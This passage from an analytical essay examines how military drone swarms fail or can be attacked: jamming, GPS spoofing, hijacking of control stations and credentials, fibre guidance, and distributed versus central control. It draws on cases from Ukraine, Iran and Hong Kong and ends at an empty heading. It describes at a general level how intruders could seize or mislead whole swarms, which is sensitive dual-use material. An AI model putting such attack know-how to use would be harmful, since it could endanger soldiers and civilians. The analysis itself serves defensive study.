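The dependence on a provider does apply to swarms. One decision affected drones along the whole front within hours, however far apart they were and whoever had built them. A swarm could be more exposed in one respect, because its members may share a few terminals, as in the plan for LUCAS. If those terminals lose service, the drones without one also lose contact with their operator.

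A partial restriction could also split a swarm. The October limit cut off only fast vehicles, so operators of a mixed swarm might have lost control of its fast attackers while still controlling its slower scouts. Testing a terminal on the ground would not have revealed the problem. A force can guard against this by testing the link at full speed before each mission and by keeping a second link from a different provider, provided the two do not depend on the same government.

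### Jamming and Russia's mesh networks

Jamming usually has a more limited reach than a provider's cut-off. A jammer affects only receivers within range, so a widely spread group may lose only some of its members, while a tightly packed one can lose contact all at once. CSIS cites a Ukrainian air force official's claim from early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Shahed-type drones in some night attacks. That figure covers only good nights and includes interference with satellite navigation, so it does not show how often jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator.

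The first Shahed-type drones that Russia launched flew a programmed route to a fixed target and sent nothing back, so they had no communications link to lose. From the summer of 2025, Russia fitted its own version, the Geran, with mesh radios that connect it to an operator on the ground. If one drone drops out, messages can travel through others. By early 2026, Gerans of every series were using the network, according to CSIS.

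After Russian attacks on trains in October 2025, Beskrestnov said that the Russian drones' network could keep relaying information even if Ukraine destroyed 80% of them, though he also said that electronic warfare could defeat it (Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech*). He gave no test results for the 80% figure, and it cannot hold for every group. Ten survivors out of 50 could keep a chain going if they were spread along the route, but not if they were all at one end. The Institute for the Study of War and CSIS both stress that the network needs many drones in the air, close enough to reach one another.

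In April 2026, Beskrestnov said that each extra relay slows the connection, so a chain works well with no more than two or three. He described an attack on his home that month in which two drones relayed signals to two others that descended to strike. A group of four could not lose 80% of its drones and still have both a relay and an attacker.

By then he had become more pessimistic about the countermeasures. According to NV's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks* (2026), he said that results were still insufficient and that interfering with satellite navigation does little against a drone that a person is steering by its onboard instruments. Operators could already guide these drones as far as Kyiv and Odesa. The best recent evidence indicates that the network works well enough to be a serious threat, but that evidence comes mainly from one expert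 on the side under attack, and nobody has published how often jamming succeeds.

These drones share a mesh network, but they are not a swarm. Russian operators use some algorithms and AI elements but also steer individual drones by hand. The network still has to connect to the operators somewhere on the ground, and Beskrestnov said the specialised team behind it had about 40 operators and engineers. That team would be much harder to replace than a relay in the air, since another relay can take over.

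### Fibre-optic cables

Some drones unwind a thin glass cable as they fly. The cable carries commands to the drone and video back, so there is no radio link to jam. The drone has to carry the spool, which limits its range and payload (Dekoder, *Glasfaser-Drohne*, 2026).

The share of the Ukrainian National Guard's drones guided by fibre rose quickly from about a fifth to 70% by September 2026, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). Units would probably not have accepted the extra weight and shorter reach if their radio drones had been getting through, though the figure does not measure how often fibre drones succeed.

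Russia has used fibre on the Molniya too. After developers added fibre control and other equipment, Molniya attacks in the summer and autumn of 2025 reached an average of 20 to 50 kilometres behind the front, well short of what Starlink later made possible. In November 2026, Beskrestnov said that Russia was using more fibre-guided Molniyas in several areas, and that they were hard to detect and electronic warfare could not stop them (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026). A Chinese company now sells reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia (Safronov, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km*, 2026), but the advertised length does not show how often a drone can fly that far without breaking the cable.

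Ukraine has responded by attacking the cable. Chapple's *«Розумний колючий дріт»* ("Smart Barbed Wire") describes a fence-like device that snags and cuts it. The fence protects only the ground where soldiers have put it up, and there are no published figures for how many drones it stops.

Fibre-optic cables make failures more independent, because a broken cable brings down only one drone. But separate cables suit a swarm badly, because the drones would have to coordinate through equipment on the ground, which brings back a single point of failure, and the cables could tangle if the drones flew close together.

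### Onboard guidance

The remaining option is to make drones less dependent on the link. A drone with a camera and recognition software can finish an attack after losing contact, and some Geran drones have carried cameras with built-in computer vision. There is much less evidence on how well this works than on mesh networks or fibre. Shield AI's success figures from Ukraine are hard to judge without knowing the level of jamming.

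The history of the Geran gives some reason to doubt that drones can do without a communications link. The Geran originally needed no operator, but Russia spent about two years adding a link because a drone on a preset course could not chase a train or choose a new target. Better recognition software could let drones do this without a link, which would make jamming much less useful. It would also mean relying on the software when nobody could correct it.

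## Spoofed positions and hijacked control

A drone that can finish an attack without its communications link still has to determine its position and whose orders to follow, and an enemy can interfere with either. News reports often call any such interference hijacking, a word that covers four outcomes with very different consequences.

Jamming can drown out the satellite signals a drone navigates by. The drone may then drift, land or crash, but the enemy does not choose where.

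In spoofing, the enemy sends false navigation signals that the drone's receiver accepts as real. The drone then carries out its own side's orders in the wrong place. An enemy with enough control over the false position may be able to steer the drone without sending it any orders.

An enemy may also read a drone's data, such as its video or planned route. Because the drone still flies normally, its operator may not notice.

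Lastly, a drone may follow the enemy's orders. Only this case is strictly hijacking, which means gaining unauthorised control of a vehicle or the system that commands it.

Evidence of one outcome is weak evidence of another, and each needs its own defence. Encrypting a video feed keeps the enemy from watching it but does not help a drone that has lost its satellite signal.

Scharre also distinguishes hacking from spoofing, and adds "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits a machine's predictable behaviour. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) report an example in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" told them that his unit uses some Russian drones' programmed reaction to jamming to keep them circling until they run out of fuel. The drones are following their own rules, without anyone having broken into them, and any other drone with the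 same rules would probably react the same way.

### One false position for the whole group

Satellite navigation suits a swarm because every drone measures its position against the same reference, but this also means that one set of false signals can mislead many drones at once. Civil GPS signals are unencrypted and unauthenticated, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), so they carry no proof of who sent them.

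Suppose ten drones are attacking a depot whose coordinates planners loaded before launch, and false signals make each drone place itself 300 metres east of its true position. All ten fly 300 metres too far west to compensate and hit whatever is there. They also place everything their cameras detect 300 metres too far east, so the common picture fills with reports that agree with one another but are wrong. If the software stores a no-attack zone around a hospital as coordinates, the zone now protects the wrong ground.

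Comparing the drones' reports with one another would not reveal spoofing, because the drones would all share the same error. Checking the reports against a source outside the navigation system would reveal it, and investigators used this kind of check to rule out spoofing at the Melbourne drone show.

The example is simpler than a real attack. False signals would probably reach the drones unevenly, so some might accept them while others still calculated their positions correctly or lost navigation. That could split the group, but the disagreement would at least give the software a warning. Spoofing can also make a receiver calculate the wrong time, so if all the swarm's clocks depend on satellites, they could share that error too.

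### Lost drones in Hong Kong and Ukraine

At a light show in 2018, 46 of 100 drones fell into Hong Kong's Victoria Harbour. The city's tourism board blamed GPS jamming and put the damage at HK$1 million at least, according to the South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming*. The drones had a function that should have returned them to their take-off point, but the board's executive director, Anthony Lau, said the interfering signals were so strong that many drones dropped. He said an initial police investigation had ruled out hacking (South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*).

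Nearly half the drones came down in one evening, but it is less certain that anyone jammed them on purpose. *Hong Kong Drone Light Show Goes Wrong* (Smith, 2018) reports that some experts doubted this because only some of the drones lost contact. Others suggested that GPS reception was weak in parts of the harbour, or that the spectators' phones had interfered. The first objection is not very strong, since jamming affects drones differently depending on where they are.

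The Ukrainian air force counts a drone as "lost" when electronic warfare keeps it from reaching its target. On 2 October 2024 Russia launched 105 Shahed-type drones, of which Ukraine shot down 78 and counted another 23, or 22%, as lost. The lost share rose to 45% over October and November, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%*, which draws on the Institute for the Study of War. Most of these drones probably had no link to an operator, because Russia only began fitting mesh radios the following summer, so interference with navigation most likely caused most of the losses.

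The 45% figure is rough because it comes from one side and includes decoys. Welsch counted about 63% of Russia's long-range drones in February 2026 as Shahed-type, with decoys making up most of the rest. If decoys have cheaper navigation equipment and get lost more often, the share for armed drones would be lower than 45%.

Russia has since made its drones less dependent on outside signals. Ukraine now has two electronic warfare "domes" over Kyiv that block drones relying on GPS or radio, but autonomous drones still hit the city, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. The claim comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, the government adviser who also described Russia's mesh network. He has an interest in better air defences for Kyiv, but little reason to exaggerate the failure of electronic warfare, his own speciality.

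A drone knocked off course can still kill people. Beskrestnov says that electronic warfare can neither shoot down nor redirect the Russian drones over Kyiv, and that those it knocks off target now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). Jamming an attack on a power station in a city may therefore save the power station but destroy a block of flats. Jamming a hundred drones could cause a hundred explosions in places nobody targeted.

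### Iran's RQ-170 claim and the Texas demonstration

In December 2011 Iran displayed an intact American RQ-170, an unarmed stealth spy drone that had disappeared over the country about a week earlier. An unnamed Iranian engineer said that Iran had brought it down by spoofing its navigation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. One senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". US officials blamed a malfunction but could not explain how Iran had got the drone in one piece.

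Iran had reason to boast, and the United States may have wanted to hide a weakness in an aircraft it was still using. WIRED's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) advised skepticism but described spoofing as not implausible, though much harder than the engineer suggested, and that assessment still seems about right.

If the engineer was telling the truth, the drone accepted a false position, but it may not have obeyed Iranian orders. Iranian lawmakers said after the capture that they were "in the final steps" of breaking the aircraft's secret code. If the code was still unbroken, Iran had probably not been commanding the drone through the aircraft's own control system.

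Much better evidence that a drone can be spoofed came six months later. In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin repeatedly took over the navigation signals of a small civilian drone from about a kilometre away. They did this at White Sands, New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The university's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration, and says that the Iranian case had underscored the fear of such attacks but "not proven" it.

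The demonstration used a single hovering drone that relied on civil signals. A test on a moving drone from 10 kilometres away was still only planned. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence about military receivers, which can use encrypted signals, or about how many members of a spread-out group would accept the same false position. Livingstone (2026) reports in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* that Lithuania has since accused Russia of steering Ukrainian drones onto allied soil.

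### Enemies who watch

Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan intercepted live video feeds from Predators, the remotely piloted aircraft that the US used for surveillance and strikes. In December 2008 American forces captured a Shiite militant whose laptop contained recordings of US drone video, and in July 2009 they found more on other militants' laptops, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* (COTS means commercial off-the-shelf).

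Insurgents' interception of US drone video feeds is among the best-supported cases, because there were captured files and the US military admitted the problem. The military then began encrypting its feeds. A senior defence official said there was no evidence that the insurgents could jam the drones' signals or take control of them (Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*).

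Ukrainian hackers from a group called Fenix got much further into Russia's drone operations. With help from volunteers from the investigative group InformNapalm, they broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian military personnel and watched the systems that attack-drone operators used. Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus’s cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants* reports that they could see flight paths, mission plans and internal chats but "could not control the drones".

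The hackers passed what they saw to Ukraine's armed forces, who used it to intercept drones and, according to InformNapalm, to strike launch sites, command posts and positions of the Rubikon drone centre. InformNapalm says the surveillance lasted six months, although the whole operation ran from at least mid-2025 to February 2026. The operation ended partly because those strikes had used up its value.

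Almost all of this rests on InformNapalm's own account. Welsch's description of the operation relies on the same source, so it is not independent confirmation. There is some physical support, since wreckage in Poland and Latvia carried serial numbers from a drone series that the operators' software and chats contained data on. This suggests that the hackers had real Russian data, though it does not confirm how many interceptions or strikes the data made possible.

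Claims of hacked drones need checking. In June 2026 a hacker group linked to Iran said it had spent months inside drones used by the FBI, and published footage as proof. The SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremists, disputed that the material came from hacked drones and found that a software platform had produced one of the videos (AFP's *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones*).

### Why the control system matters most

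The militants could see what one Predator was looking at from its video, while the Ukrainians had access to the operators' systems and could see where many drones were going before they arrived. This helped the Ukrainians defeat attacks without taking control of the drones. Watching may have been more useful than a takeover, since the first false order would have alerted the Russians to the intrusion.

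The difference grows if an intruder can also send orders. An intruder who takes over one drone in a swarm of 100 gains one weapon and a way to send false reports to the other 99, whose software may be able to filter them out. Taking over the control station would let the intruder give all 100 drones the same order at once, and the order would look genuine because it would come from the right place with the right credentials. With a system like the Pentagon's planned Orchestrator, the order could reach drones from several manufacturers.

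Software updates give attackers another central point of access. In November 2026 a Russian technology site reported that hackers had grounded German military drones with a single infected update (SecurityLab's *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* (2026), "Hackers Grounded German Military Drones"). This is an uncorroborated report in the Russian press about a country that supports Ukraine, so it deserves a lot of caution. Even the headline describes the drones as grounded, not as under the hackers' control.

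Mass fratricide, Scharre's worst case, could also start with an intruder who turns a force's weapons against it. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly troops might dismiss it as a clumsy trick, and one who receives the coordinates of his own base as a target might assume a mistake. An autonomous weapon that accepts such an order would carry it out unless programmers had built in a check for that kind of mistake. Software has improved a great deal since Scharre wrote in 2016, and a current AI model could probably recognise the coordinates of its own base, but every copy would miss the same errors.

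### Has anyone taken over an armed swarm?

There is no documented case of an enemy taking over an armed swarm as of December 2026.

The closest well-sourced account involves single drones. Secret told Laichter and Moroziuk that his unit had posed as the operator of Russian drones and sent them false commands, which made drones fall to the ground. If he is right, these drones did obey an enemy, but only by crashing. This is one officer's account, and he said the technique had worked "for a time", which suggests the Russians eventually fixed the problem. Beskrestnov's statement that electronic warfare cannot redirect drones does not necessarily contradict him, because Beskrestnov was talking about the long-range drones over Kyiv.

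The lack of a known case involving a swarm is only mildly reassuring, because there have been few armed swarms to attack. The Florida exercise of January 2026 was the first swarm exercise on US soil to use live ordnance, according to officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). The combat uses that Swarmer reports from Ukraine are too few to rule out a rare takeover, and they are weak evidence about an enemy who has not yet tried one. Both a military that lost control of a swarm and the enemy that took it over would probably keep quiet about it.

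### Authenticated orders

The basic defence against false commands is authentication. The control station uses a secret key to generate a code for each order, and the drone checks the code before acting. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid code or alter an order unnoticed, provided the method is sound and the key stays secret. Each order also needs a unique number or an expiry time so that the drone can reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

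Encryption hides a message's contents. A swarm needs it as well as authentication, because an enemy who can read orders but cannot forge them still learns where the drones are going.

A valid code proves only that the sender had the key, not that the sender was authorised to use it. The Ukrainian hackers were using Russian personnel's own accounts. If those accounts had let them command drones, a check on the drone might well have accepted their orders as genuine.

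### Limits on one credential

Designers can also limit how many drones any one credential (a key, password or account) can command. Suppose each credential has a 1% chance of being in enemy hands during an operation. If one credential commands all 100 drones, the enemy has a 1% chance of controlling the whole swarm. If ten credentials command ten drones each, and thefts are independent, the chance that the enemy has at least one credential rises to about 9.6%, but the chance that it has all ten falls to one in 10²⁰. In both cases, the enemy controls an average of one drone.

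The benefit disappears if all ten credentials are on the same server, because one break-in would give an attacker all of them. It also shrinks if a senior administrator's account can override the ten credentials.

Limits can apply to the type of order as well. A force might let any operator tell the drones to hold fire, but require two people at separate stations to add a new target area. The extra approval takes time, which units under attack may not have. Making the drones easy to stop also makes it easier for an intruder to stop them, though this is usually much less dangerous than making it easy for an intruder to start an attack.

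A drone can enforce some limits itself. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for civilian search-and-rescue swarms that treats the swarm's coordination software as untrusted. A separate hardware safety monitor on each drone checks the software's movement commands and overrides any that would break fixed safety rules. The flight computer also keeps the drone inside a permitted area.

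The monitor was designed mainly to contain faults, but the same idea would limit an intruder. If the permitted area were fixed before launch and no radio message could change it, someone who stole the coordinator's credentials could not send the drones to a city outside it. The intruder could still misuse the drones inside the area, however, and the commander would also be unable to redirect them outside it.

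### Checking the position

A drone needs a second source of position data to check its satellite position against. Inertial sensors measure the drone's acceleration and rotation, and software uses these measurements to calculate how far it has moved. The sensors don't rely on an outside signal that an attacker could jam or spoof.

However, errors from inertial sensors build up. A constant error of *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Inertial sensors are therefore good for checking position over short periods, but unreliable on a long flight unless something corrects them.

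A camera can provide the correction by matching the ground below to stored maps or images. This works badly over open water or in fog, and after heavy snow or bombing the ground may no longer resemble the stored image. Every drone in a swarm will probably carry the same map, so a mistake in the map would be another error they all share.

Special antennas instead protect the satellite signal itself. An antenna with several elements can work out which direction interference is coming from and become less sensitive in that direction, while still receiving satellites elsewhere in the sky. Defence24's *The transformation of the “Geran-2” strike drones into a network-centred combat system* describes how Russia has combined such antennas with inertial sensors on its version of the Shahed. Defence24's analysts infer, partly from the cameras seen on some drones, that newer models may also match camera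 images with maps.

Defence24 describes the result as a redundant system, in which one channel automatically compensates if another fails. The reports from Kyiv suggest that this works reasonably well against jamming, though there are no published figures for each component. The components are not fully independent, since they all serve the same mission plan. If the plan contains the wrong coordinates, better navigation makes the drones more likely to reach the wrong place.

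Unlike a lone drone, a swarm can check its satellite positions by measuring the distances between its members with radio or cameras and comparing them with the distances the positions imply. A mismatch would show that at least some positions were wrong. But if every position had shifted by the same amount, as in the depot example, the distances would still match.

Drones also need a rule for what to do when the sources disagree. In Giacomossi and colleagues' design, a drone lands if the quality of its satellite positioning falls below a limit. That is sensible for a search-and-rescue drone over a sparsely populated area. But if an armed drone landed in enemy territory, the enemy would get its explosives, software and any keys on board. Jamming could make a whole group land there together.

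### A target of one in a billion hours

Giacomossi and colleagues also rated how bad various failures of a civilian swarm would be, using the severity categories of civil aviation, and set a maximum probability for each:

| Hazard | Severity | Target probability per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised control of the swarm | Catastrophic | below 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Several drones collide in the air or with terrain | Catastrophic | below 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
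| One drone crashes out of control | Hazardous | below 1 in 10,000,000 |
| The command link fails | Major | below 1 in 100,000 |
| The swarm fails to detect the search target | Minor | below 1 in 1,000 |

The target rate for unauthorised control is 10,000 times lower than for a lost link, although these drones carry no weapons. For an armed swarm, the last row would also need a new rating. Overlooking a lost hiker on one pass is a minor failure if another drone can search again, but mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher would be a serious one.

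The one in a billion is a design target, and nobody has measured whether any swarm meets it. The paper presents a concept and leaves hardware and flight tests for later. Its reliability calculation covers only the crash of a single drone. There, Giacomossi and colleagues assume that the flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's own hardware fails undetected once in 100 million. If the monitor catches a share *C* of the flight computer's failures, the target requires

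10⁻⁴ × (1 − *C*) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

so the monitor must catch more than 99.91% of them. For unauthorised control there is no such calculation. The paper lists authenticated encryption as the protection and does not estimate how often it would fail.

Tests could not realistically show that takeovers occur less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, of continuous flight. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a takeover, or roughly 340 years for 1,000 swarms flying day and night.

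A rate per hour is also an awkward measure of an attack. Engineers can estimate next year's motor failures from last year's because motors wear out at a fairly steady rate. But a weakness in a control system may cause no takeovers for years, until an enemy finds it and uses it in a single night on every swarm with the same software.

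## Whether distributed control removes the risk

A control station that can order every drone at once is an obvious target, so some specialists conclude that a swarm should not have one. If the drones carry the coordinating software themselves and divide tasks by radio, no single vehicle is essential. When the enemy shoots some of them down, the rest share the unfinished tasks.

### The case for having no centre

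*Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025), an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, compares central and distributed control in an imagined battle between two sides with 500 drones each. One operator directs the Blue drones, which fly scripted formations and each attack a nearby enemy. The Red drones keep a shared picture over short-range radio and assign one drone to each target, even while jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Only Red can adapt as a group when something unexpected happens, and Blue's central control is a single point of failure.

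Part of Red's advantage comes from coordination rather than from having no central planner. If 500 drones each chose one of 500 targets at random, about 184 targets would have no attacker and many others would have more than one. A central planner could also prevent this, for as long as it survived and could reach the drones.

Bates and Quick concede that central control is easier to scale up, but say it is easier to defeat. They want the Pentagon to buy software like that used in data centres, where engineers expect individual machines to fail. Bates runs a start-up that licenses such software, so she has a commercial interest in the argument. The battle they describe is a thought experiment rather than a test.

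The Pentagon has accepted at least part of the argument. Its Swarm Forge solicitation asked for decentralised control to avoid single points of failure if one system dropped out, DefenseScoop reports. Companies sent a record 133 submissions for the programme's Crucible 2 event, according to ExecutiveGov.

DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a call for research on large groups of AI agents, describes central orchestration as a "catastrophic single point of failure". But it also says "decentralized coordination alone is insufficient", because each agent needs controls that keep it to its role and mission.

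### What changes for each shared part

The solicitation addresses the loss of a vehicle, but a swarm that can survive the loss of any one vehicle can still fail because of something that every vehicle carries or receives.

| Shared part | Effect of distributing control | What the drones still share |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Removes the dependence | The order they are carrying out |
| Coordination software | Leaves it intact | The program's bugs and settings |
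| Recognition model | Leaves it intact | The model's blind spots |
| Data link | Reduces it | The link to the commander |
| Navigation | Leaves it mostly intact | Satellite signals or stored maps |
| Credentials | Depends on who can give orders | Any key that every drone accepts |

A bug in a central planner already affects every drone, so copying the planner onto 100 drones does not help. It may make recovery harder, because a crew can restart or replace one planner on the ground but would have to correct 100 in the air.

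Distributed control reduces the risk from the data link but does not remove it. Drones can relay messages around a lost member, as Russia's mesh-linked drones do, but a new order still has to enter the swarm from outside.

In one scheme that DARPA describes, a person gives a mission to whichever agents are within reach, and they pass it on to the rest. This leaves no central station to break into, but an intruder might need to deceive only one agent. Signed orders would prevent this, but the whole swarm would then depend on the signer's key staying secret.

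### Simulated losses

Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, measured what a swarm loses by having no central planner. He simulated 34 drones that had to fill 34 positions in a picture, as in a light show. In the distributed versions, each drone claims a position and keeps renewing its claim by radio. Unrenewed claims fade, which is how the other drones detect a loss. He compared these versions with a central planner that assigned the positions and always knew which drones were still flying.

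| Median time, or share of positions | Central planner | Two distributed controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the picture in normal conditions | 95 ticks | 104 ticks each |
| Forming it in the hardest conditions | 100 ticks | 183 and 190 ticks |
| Restoring it after half the drones vanish | 27 ticks | 128 and 186 ticks |
| Important positions filled during constant losses and arrivals | 86% | 84–85% |

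A tick is one round of messages, decisions and movement. At ten ticks a second, the planner would repair the picture in under three seconds and the distributed controllers in about 13 and 19 seconds. In the hardest conditions, the drones had short-range radios, lost half their messages and could see only part of the picture.

Much of the delay comes from waiting to be sure that a drone is lost. A claim that loses half its strength every *h* ticks takes *h* log₂ 20 ticks to fall from full strength to 5%, the level at which another drone may take the position. For the slower controller, this was about 79 ticks. A shorter *h* would speed up repairs, but the swarm would more often mistake a drone with a bad radio for a lost one.

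Horaira's central planner had no communication overhead and never failed, so its times are a best case. *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm* (2025) warns of severe delays in collecting information and sending commands once a swarm reaches hundreds or thousands of members. Both distributed controllers restored the picture in 96% of runs after half the drones were lost. A central planner that failed only when the enemy disabled it would be more reliable only if the chance of its being disabled were below 4%. Such a low chance seems optimistic against an enemy who is looking for the controller.

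Distributed control replaced one dependence with another, because the drones now had to pass on one another's claims. When Horaira stopped them from doing so, they did not form the picture in any run. After a loss of 75%, the two controllers restored it in only 71% and 88% of runs.

A hierarchy keeps some central coordination while spreading out the work, and *Sustainable Air-Ground Integrated Coverage Networks* (2026) describes it as easier to scale than purely central control. However, losing a leader can cut off every robot below it. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, addressed this by having the robots form their own hierarchy and replace a failed leader with the nearest robot. They simulated 65 robots in two sets of 50 trials, giving each robot a one-third chance of failing in one set and a two-thirds chance in the other. The available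 survivors regrouped and continued in every trial, even when the top robot had failed. A 30-second loss of all wireless communication left no more than three robots behind in any trial.

These are good results, but they concern robots that failed independently. Even at the higher failure rate, the chance of losing all 65 at once was about 1 in 280 billion. All the robots ran the same program, and the trials did not test a fault in it. The replacement leader also kept the old leader's goals, so a mission would continue after its leader failed, even if the mission was mistaken.

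In five trials with a small group of real robots, when a flying robot failed, some of the ground robots below it in the hierarchy lost their connection. The rest continued as long as at least one robot of each type still worked.

The evidence for mixing central guidance with local control is thinner. Park, Jung and Kim (2026), in *LAEI*, simulated five drones under a mothership that assigned goals and recommended limits on speed and spacing. Each drone chose its own movements. The group finished in 84 steps, compared with 100 for a learned controller without the mothership. When the researchers removed one working drone, adjusting the others' goals raised their coverage from 83.1% to 85.8%. They did not remove the mothership in these trials, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when it fails.

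Nobody appears to have published a trial in which centrally controlled, hierarchical and distributed versions of the same armed swarm suffer the same losses, including the loss of the controller. DARPA's programme may come closest, but its first phase, planned to last nine months, is due to compare decentralised groups of AI agents with centrally run ones only in simulation.

### Radio traffic

Drones with no planner to direct them have to coordinate by exchanging messages. In Horaira's simulations, each drone received messages from an average of 17 neighbours per tick in a swarm of 34, and from 37 in a swarm of 300. Each message listed every drone's position, so the number of entries a drone received per tick rose from 17 × 34 = 578 to 37 × 300 = 11,100. The data per drone grew about nineteenfold while the swarm grew about ninefold. Horaira did not limit bandwidth, and says that sending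 only recent changes would reduce the load.

DARPA treats this growth as a research problem. In the first phase of its programme, the number of messages may grow with the square of the number of agents, *n*. The target is growth proportional to *n* log *n* in the second phase and ideally to *n* in the third. For 1,000 agents, ignoring constant factors, that is a million messages in the first phase, about 10,000 in the second and 1,000 in the third. Judging by these targets, coordinating that many agents with so few messages still seems some way off.

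### Behaviour that is hard to predict

Emergent coordination is hard to design as well as hard to predict. Zhu and colleagues say that even experienced researchers often need long trial and error to produce one new behaviour.

Testing is also harder. In its call for proposals, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) asks for drones that work in a "non-deterministic manner". The same starting conditions need not lead to the same actions, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. DefenseScoop reports that officials also want to be able to adjust confidence thresholds during a mission, so the swarm may attack with settings that the testers did not approve.

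Horaira's drones had no leader, but they all used the same settings, so bad settings could make the whole swarm fail. He tuned one version of his controller on two shapes, a star and a heart, in the easier conditions, where it beat his hand-chosen settings by 16%. In the hardest conditions, the tuned version never formed the heart, while the hand-chosen settings formed it in 63% of runs.

### Orders to stop

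A distributed swarm can continue without its commander, which is a drawback when the commander wants it to stop. In Park and colleagues' design, drones that lose contact with the mothership keep following their last valid guidance until they regain it. If armed drones did the same, nobody could call off an attack while they were out of contact.

Repeating the order helps if messages get lost at random. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 50% chance of missing each transmission, as in Horaira's hardest conditions. After ten independent transmissions, there is a 9% chance that at least one drone has missed them all. After twenty, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. But repeating the order doesn't help if a drone is out of range, and the commander cannot tell whether a silent drone has crashed or is still attacking.

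The problem is worse if the swarm splits into two groups that cannot communicate with each other. If the software treats weapons as lost when contact with them ends, each group might take over the other's targets. A stop order could then reach one group while the other attacked both sets of targets.

Designers could prevent this by letting a group take on new tasks only if it contains more than half the original drones. However, a swarm that had actually lost 60 of its 100 drones would then stop reassigning tasks, the ability that made distributed control attractive. Software on a surviving drone cannot reliably tell whether the missing drones have been destroyed or are only out of contact, so the choice depends on whether an unfinished mission or an unwanted attack would be worse. For an armed swarm near civilians, an unwanted attack would usually be worse.

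### Standard parts or mixed ones

Drones under distributed control still share the same software and recognition model, so reducing that dependence requires making the drones differ. In *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on mixed swarms and concluded that they are more resilient, partly because identical members tend to fail in the same way.

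They count a swarm as mixed if its members differ in role, hardware or operating environment, but some of these differences do little about shared faults. Scouts, relays and attackers could form a mixed swarm while all running the same recognition model and making the same mistake. Specialisation can also create new weak points, as with Zhu's robots, which needed at least one working member of each type. The Pentagon's definition is more useful here because CDAO wants command, control and autonomy from several vendors, rather than several aircraft from one.

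Joshi and colleagues also propose a resilience index:

R = average of (performance under failure *f* / normal performance), over all the types of failure considered

Averaging performance across types of failure gives each type the same weight and can hide a total loss. Suppose one swarm keeps 95% of its performance under nine types of failure and loses everything under the tenth, while a second keeps 80% under all ten. The first scores 0.855 and the second 0.80, although many commanders would rightly prefer the second. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard measures, which makes claims about the benefits of diversity hard to compare.

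Running different software on some of the drones could greatly reduce the risk of losing the whole swarm. In the earlier beta-factor example, a shared fault destroyed all 100 drones on one mission in 200. Suppose half the drones instead run a second program with the same failure rate. If the two programs' faults are independent, total loss falls to one mission in 40,000, though the chance of losing at least half the swarm roughly doubles. If a tenth of the faults are common to both programs, total loss occurs about once in 2,000 missions, which is a tenfold improvement rather than the 200-fold improvement from independent faults.

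DARPA states in its announcement that high-performing AI models converge on very similar internal representations of common concepts, and it hopes to use this similarity to make one control method work across different models. The similarity may also be one reason why an input that deceives one model often deceives others.

Mixed fleets are also harder to build and operate. Joshi and colleagues found that different vehicles need their own controllers, and sometimes relay vehicles to translate between communication systems. Many planning methods are designed for identical vehicles. A damaged fast drone must be replaced by another fast drone, whereas in a fleet of identical drones any drone can take over any role.

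RUSI sets out the industrial case for common standards. Most European militaries buy only enough cheap drones for training, and sometimes fewer, so manufacturers struggle to maintain production lines for a war. If civilian factories and allies had access to the software architecture and its interfaces, the factories could help with production in a crisis and the allies could connect their own systems. Small companies could build a good boat or aircraft and rely on common software for command, control and autonomy.

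That arrangement makes the hardware more varied but concentrates the risk in the software. A military could keep most of the industrial benefit by standardising the messages that vehicles exchange and buying at least two independently developed programs to handle them. A mistake in the message standard could still affect every program. The extra cost may not be worthwhile for cheap surveillance drones, but it is easier to justify for the software that chooses targets, where a shared mistake could kill people.

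### Central limits and local decisions

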